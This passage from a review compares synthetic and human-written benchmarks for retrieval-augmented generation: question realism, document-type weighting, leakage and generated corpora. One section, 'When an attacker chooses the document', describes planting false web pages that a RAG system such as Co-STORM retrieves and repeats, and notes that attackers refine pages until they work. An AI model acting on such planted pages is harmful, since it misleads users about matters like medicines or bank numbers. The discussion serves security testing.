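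The exception was Context Precision, which measures whether the relevant chunks rank near the top. Its average τ was only 0.08. The top chunk was usually enough to answer a generated question, but human questions often needed more than one chunk. The one-chunk system therefore scored worse on most of the human sets, but not on the generated sets.

Agreement was much weaker when retrieval stayed the same and the generator varied. The five generators were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. For several combinations of question set and measure, τ was close to zero or negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific than the human ones. One human question in ASQA is how many state parks there are in Virginia, while a generated one is which award Ethan Peck won at a film festival in 2009. They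 also suggest that GPT-4o's questions may have favoured GPT-4o.

The reference answers could also have distorted the rankings. For the Pega sets, experts produced them by editing the chatbots' answers, which may favour generators that write like those chatbots. But the rankings also disagreed on measures that use no reference answer, so the questions must be part of the explanation.

Systems consistently scored lower on the human questions, so the generated tests overstated performance even where they ranked systems correctly. The agreement on retrieval settings is limited evidence for the generated tests, because there were only four systems and they differed mainly in how much text they retrieved. Retrieving more usually helped, and that pattern is easy to detect with any test. Not all the human questions were typical of real use, since crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions and an expert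 removed irrelevant ones from one of the Pega sets.

### Questions from students and encyclopedia readers

Two studies from 2026 compared generated questions with users' own questions, and both found that the generated questions favoured more resource-intensive search methods. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. A survey of 89 students collected 322 questions they had recently needed answered.

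The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, and the students' questions averaged 6.8. A generated question might be about which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student might write only "Timetable?" The students also asked about far fewer topics. The generated questions drew on 165 sources, while the student questions that had a source drew on 53, and the academic calendar was the source for a quarter of those questions.

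The researchers measured Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right source was among the top five results. Hybrid search combines keyword and dense search. The last row of the table shows the score for always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question.

| Search method | Hit@5, generated questions | Hit@5, student questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ChromaDB | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
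| Dense, Qdrant | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, Qdrant | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always the same five pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

Performance was 29 to 37 points lower on the students' questions than on the generated ones, so the generated questions were a poor guide to how well the search methods would do. No search method beat the fixed list on the students' questions. The list has an unfair advantage, because it depends on knowing which pages the students would request, but its score shows that a Hit@5 of 0.53 proves little about a search method when so many requests are for the same few pages.

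Kucia and Gawlik's conclusion that relying on generated questions can reverse the choice of retriever is stronger than their results support. Only 165 student questions had a source page, so the difference between 0.527 and 0.545 is three questions. Hybrid search had a clear advantage on the generated questions but no detectable one on the students' questions, and it took eight times as long as the fastest method. That is enough reason not to use it, but it doesn't show that hybrid search is worse.

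The retrieval test also left out 157 student questions (49 percent) because no single page could answer them. They needed live data or personal details, or were too ambiguous. Every generated question was generated from a source page, so the generated set could not test whether the chatbot recognises questions it cannot answer.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) examines whether a language model should rewrite each query before a search. Hussain and Nielbo had access to the search logs of the Danish national encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. One rewriting method, HyDE, has a model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for text that resembles it. They compared HyDE with four other methods on 1,000 real queries and three synthetic sets of 1,000 each. GPT-5.2 wrote the first synthetic set from the articles, and GPT-3.5 rewrote those queries as keywords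 for the second set and as conversational questions for the third.

The encyclopedia's system declines to answer when a search returns nothing, so Hussain and Nielbo focused on coverage, the share of queries for which a search returns at least one source. Hybrid search without rewriting covered 72.2 percent of the real queries, and HyDE covered 86.4 percent. On the synthetic sets, methods that used a language model covered 93 to 95 percent, far more than the other methods. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that synthetic queries create a "coverage illusion", in which rewriting seems necessary for over 90 percent of queries when only 27.8 percent of real ones need it.

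The two percentages do not seem to measure the same thing. The 27.8 percent is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found nothing. On the synthetic keyword queries, hybrid search covered 32.9 points less than HyDE, which implies it covered about 60 percent of them. By the same measure, about 40 percent of the synthetic queries needed rewriting, so the gap between real and synthetic queries is closer to 12 points than to 60.

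A benchmark score's effect on the choice of system is better evidence. Hussain and Nielbo designed a cascade that runs hybrid search first and uses a language model only if that search returns nothing. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Queries | Cascade's average score minus HyDE's |
|---|---|
| Real | +0.140 |
| Synthetic, conversational | +0.010 |
| Synthetic, as first written | −0.048 |
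| Synthetic, keywords | −0.139 |

A developer who tested only on the synthetic keywords would choose HyDE for every query, which gave real users worse answers and took 96 seconds on average instead of 66. When hybrid search had already found a source for a real query, HyDE made the answer worse in 21.2 percent of cases and better in 19.3 percent. The cascade's advantage depends partly on the rule that an unanswered query scores 1. A system that could answer from memory would lose less when a search failed.

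The two studies suggest opposite lessons about short queries. Adding keyword search did not help with the students' questions, but it raised coverage of the encyclopedia's real queries from 62.6 to 72.2 percent. The collections may explain the difference. Someone who types "human anatomy" into an encyclopedia is often naming an article, whereas a student who types "Session end date?" may need a calendar page that never uses those words. A rule about query length will therefore not carry over from one collection to another, so a developer needs a sample of the queries the system will receive.

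### How the mix of documents changes the ranking

A benchmark can also mislead by giving the wrong weight to each kind of document. Suppose that *p*ᵢ is the prevalence of document type *i*, the share of real queries for which the search returns that type, and *a*ᵢ is the system's accuracy with it. The expected accuracy is:

*E* = Σ *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

This example uses two invented systems and three types of document, whose prevalences add up to 1. When a document is insufficient, the right response may be to answer from memory or to report that the evidence does not settle the question.

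| Document | System A | System B | Equal weights | Weights in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1/3 | 0.45 |
| Insufficient | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1/3 | 0.05 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each document type, A has an expected accuracy of 0.73 and B 0.67. Weighting the types by their shares in real use reverses the ranking, with A at 0.70 (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.80) and B at 0.78. If misleading documents stay at 5 percent, B leads whenever insufficient ones make up more than 22.5 percent.

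The weights in this example are invented, but about half of the relevant evidence in DRUID was also insufficient. CounterFact and ConflictQA contain no such evidence, so a ranking on either would not reflect B's main strength.

Some tools let testers choose the mix of questions. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes one, DataMorgana, which generates questions from a collection of documents and has settings for the types of question and the kinds of user. Testers can use these settings to match a test to real use only if they know what real use looks like. Even a small survey can help. Kucia and Gawlik found that class schedules accounted for 27.0 percent of the students' questions but 8.3 percent of the generated ones. When the mix is unknown, researchers can publish a separate score for each type of question so that readers can apply their own weights.

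A benchmark score with correct weights can still be inaccurate for real use if the test documents of some type are easier or harder than real ones. On general health questions, for example, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 33 points lower with false pages that a model had written from scratch than with harmful pages written by people. At a prevalence of 5 percent, replacing one kind of page with the other changes the expected accuracy by less than 2 points, but it matters far more to someone who wants to know how the system behaves when it retrieves a harmful page.

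### When an attacker chooses the document

Weighting by prevalence means assuming that documents arrive independently of the system's weaknesses, but an attacker looks for those weaknesses. If someone plants a false page that affects one query in a thousand, overall accuracy can fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, too little for an ordinary benchmark to detect. But system B in the invented example would answer only 40 percent of the affected queries correctly, and those queries might concern a medicine or a bank's telephone number.

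Even A's 80 percent may be too optimistic, because it is an average over misleading documents. An attacker can try several versions of a page and keep the one that works. A security test should therefore estimate how well the system copes with the most effective document an attacker could get it to retrieve, as well as with a typical one.

Retrieval limits the damage from an attack, which succeeds only if the attacker's page reaches the prompt and the model then follows it. In the test of planted promotions, Co-STORM received the altered page in about 60 percent of runs and named the invented entity in about half of those, so the attack succeeded in about 30 percent of all runs. A test that pastes the page into the prompt skips retrieval, so it can overstate the risk.

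### What synthetic documents make possible

Some events, such as attacks, are too rare to study by waiting for them to happen. At the rate of misinformation in CONFLICTS (5 of 458 queries), collecting 500 natural cases would take about 46,000 queries, and people would have to check the results for each one. A researcher can instead write 500 false pages in a day and know exactly what is false in each.

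Invented facts also prevent a model from answering from memory. In *Construction of a Japanese RAG Benchmark Using Synthetic Documents*, Li, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write about things and events that do not exist. Their earlier slides, *実在しないエンティティや出来事に関する合成文書を用いたRAGベンチマークの構築* (李, 大萩 and colleagues, 2025), describe 161 documents with 561 questions. The documents imitate encyclopedia entries, news, product reviews and company rules. One reports on a drone that carries up to 30 kilograms of bagged rice at a time, and a question asks how many drones it would take to move 150 kilograms in one trip. A model needs the 30-kilogram limit from the document to work out the answer, which is five.

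People removed any document that contradicted known facts. One removed document described an invented element, Ortal, with atomic number 79, which is gold's. A model that had learned this fact might reject the document, while one that hadn't would accept it, so the question would partly measure each model's prior knowledge. Without documents, the models answered almost nothing correctly except by guessing between two options. The researchers deliberately excluded conflicts between documents and prior knowledge, so the benchmark cannot test how models handle them.

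Known labels also make it easier to find the cause of an error. One of the Japanese documents describes a country whose eastern border is a river. When asked which bank the country is on, GPT-4o answered the east bank. It had evidently found the relevant sentence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and neither a faulty memory nor a bad search could explain the mistake.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *PRGB Benchmark*, separate reading from memory in another way. They replace the answer in each document with a placeholder and fill it with several values in turn. For example, if a document gives the date of a Mozart performance, the model has to report whichever date the current version contains. The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese samples, and the main tests used three values for each. Qwen 2.5 models answered correctly for some values and incorrectly for others on about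 30 percent of the samples. A test with only one value per sample would not have shown this inconsistency.

The same benchmark varies the difficulty of the irrelevant documents while keeping their number at five. Weak noise documents cover an unrelated subject, moderate ones cover a similar subject, and hard ones give general information that may conflict with the specific answer. On the Chinese questions, replacing five weak documents with one weak, three moderate and one hard lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 95.3 to 80.8 percent, while the 72B model's fell only from 95.6 to 92.9 percent. The harder documents revealed a 12-point difference between two models that had scored almost the same with weak noise.

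A new value, like a swapped name, may not fit the rest of the document. Tan and colleagues had people check for such inconsistencies, but only in the roughly 30 percent of samples that several models had answered incorrectly. This check could have missed inconsistencies that did not stop the models from answering correctly.

*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applies controlled changes to real text. A language model generated 48,322 questions from more than 400 company filings, economic surveys and housing reports. The researchers change the question, for example by adding typing errors, or change the document by deleting the answer or translating the text into another language and back. They also test the model with passages from three retrievers. If a robust model can answer a question correctly without a passage, it should still do so whatever passage it is given. Otherwise, it should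 answer when the passage contains the answer and decline when the passage does not.

| Model | Changed questions | Changed documents | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.631 | 0.469 | 0.592 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.612 | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

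Seven of the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tested did worst with changed documents. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini did worst with retrieved passages, although the researchers describe changed documents as the weakest point of every model. The ranking also depends on which documents the test uses. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score with changed documents but only the seventh highest with retrieved passages. Developers can use the separate scores to find what to fix, but the score for retrieved passages is the most relevant to choosing a model for a real search.

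Generated questions can also distinguish between systems when human-written ones are too easy. In *CoverSynth*, Sharma, Shanker and colleagues (2026) generated questions to cover more of a collection and more kinds of request. On RepLiQA, a collection of fictional documents, every search system they tested found all the necessary documents for 91 percent of the human-written questions but only 12 percent of the generated ones. They also compared three Claude models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, in two agent programs on two collections. The larger model did clearly better in all 12 comparisons on generated questions and in 4 of 12 on human-written ones.

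This is good evidence that the generated questions are more sensitive to differences between models, but not that they predict real use better, because Sharma and colleagues assumed that the larger model should do better. If users ask questions as easy as the human-written ones in RepLiQA, the cheapest model may be good enough. The generated set did show that models often failed to recognise when a request was ambiguous or lacked a necessary detail, which a set of answerable questions would not reveal.

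### The costs of natural tests

Natural text avoids these doubts about realism, but it is harder to label. Annotators disagreed about what some of DRUID's evidence supported, and in RAGuard, a post was labelled misleading if GPT-4 reached the wrong verdict from it. Even questions with marked answers can have poor labels. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the passages that people had marked as sufficient in TechQA, a set of technical support questions, and it answered only 61 percent of the questions correctly. Some of those errors may be the model's own, but it answered 72 percent correctly when the questions were generated from the same collection. If a marked passage lacks part of the answer, a system that retrieves it will fail even though its retriever worked.

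Public text also leaks into training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on questions from three benchmarks without giving it any documents, in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*. It correctly answered 50.0 percent of the questions from HotpotQA, 62.9 percent from 2WikiMultihopQA and 75.0 percent from QASC. A RAG system built on GPT-5 could therefore do well on these questions with a bad retriever, and two systems with very different retrievers could get similar scores.

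Leakage usually gets worse as a benchmark ages, because new models train on more of the text that contains its answers. The answers can also become wrong. ASQA's reference answer on Virginia's state parks gives a total of 38 as of 2016, so a system that finds a newer figure could lose marks. Synthetic questions about real documents age too, but their makers can replace them easily. *RARE*'s questions come from recent reports for this reason, and its software can generate more when new reports appear.

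Natural tests are also often narrow, because researchers study whatever records they can get. DRUID covers claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, and the two studies of real queries cover one encyclopedia and one faculty. Private questions and company files are even harder to publish. A result from natural data may therefore be accurate for its own setting but not for another, as the opposite results for keyword search suggest.

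### Designs that combine the two

One compromise is to keep the structure of a real passage and replace its facts. Liu and colleagues' SeedRG does this with existing questions and their passages. GPT-4o mini replaces each name in the question, passage and answer with an unfamiliar one of the same kind, such as one composer with another. Changing all related names together should avoid the contradictions that single swaps create. SeedRG then checks that the chain of facts leading to the answer has kept its structure. It also puts the new question to the model three times without the passage and rejects the question if any answer is correct.

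The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the original and rewritten questions. The last two columns show its accuracy without documents plus the gain that Liu and colleagues report when it received the right documents.

| Question set | No documents, original | No documents, rewritten | Right documents, original | Right documents, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 50.0% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 43.2% |
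| 2WikiMultihopQA | 62.9% | 11.4% | 82.9% | 57.1% |
| QASC | 75.0% | 14.0% | 93.0% | 85.0% |

The rewriting removed most of the leakage. GPT-5's accuracy on HotpotQA when given the right documents also fell by almost half, although Liu and colleagues argue that the rewriting preserved the difficulty. Part of that drop was intended, because the model got less help from memory. But a strong model should answer most questions correctly from passages that contain the answers, so GPT-4o mini's rewriting probably made some questions unclear or unanswerable. Text can become less clear even when the chain of facts stays the same.

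Another compromise is to keep the documents natural and generate only the questions. For *LiveRAG* (2025), the researchers had a language model list topics and subtopics, which they used to search FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They removed duplicates and pages that were too short or too long, then used DataMorgana to generate questions from the rest. The retriever has to search real web text, but every question is based on a page that can answer it, while a real user may ask something that no page answers.

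When real documents are confidential, researchers can generate a whole collection. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) created about 500,000 documents for an invented software company called Redwood Inference, including chat messages, emails, support tickets and meeting transcripts. People and a language model first worked out the company's projects, staff and filing system, so that separate documents would refer to the same events. The researchers then misfiled some documents and added near-copies with changed facts. The benchmark's 500 questions range from simple lookups to requests for information the company does not have.

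Sun and colleagues validated the collection by comparing it with documents from their own company, Onyx, and with a set of web pages. They converted the documents to embeddings and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Average similarity | Generated company | Onyx | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each document and its ten nearest | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
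| Documents in the same cluster | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Documents in different clusters | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The first row matters most for retrieval because a search is most likely to confuse near neighbours. The generated collection matches Onyx on this measure. It is less realistic in its topics, which separate less clearly than Onyx's. The difference between the last two rows is 0.20 for Onyx and 0.11 for the generated collection, which is close to the 0.09 for web pages. The researchers suggest that language models struggle to write realistic material on side topics. They also report that the generated chats stay unnaturally focused and that supposedly random timestamps include numbers such as 123456789.

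People could not check every possible answer in the company's 500,000 documents, so the researchers treat the labels as provisional. They used three search systems to look for documents the original labels had missed, and a panel of three model judges to decide whether each was necessary. Corrections from later users go into new versions, but the leaderboard keeps the original labels so that its scores remain comparable.

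The validation covers the documents but not the questions. Only 20 of the 500 questions (4 percent) concern information absent from the collection, and all three search systems in the first tests handled every one correctly. In the Warsaw survey, no single page contained the answer to 49 percent of the questions. Employees may ask fewer such questions than students do, but a company that chose a system by its total score here would learn little about how it handles them. Keyword search scored highest in the first tests, with 68.8 percent of answers correct, against 51.4 percent for dense search. The researchers could check whether that ranking holds in use by running both methods on Onyx's own documents with questions its employees have asked.
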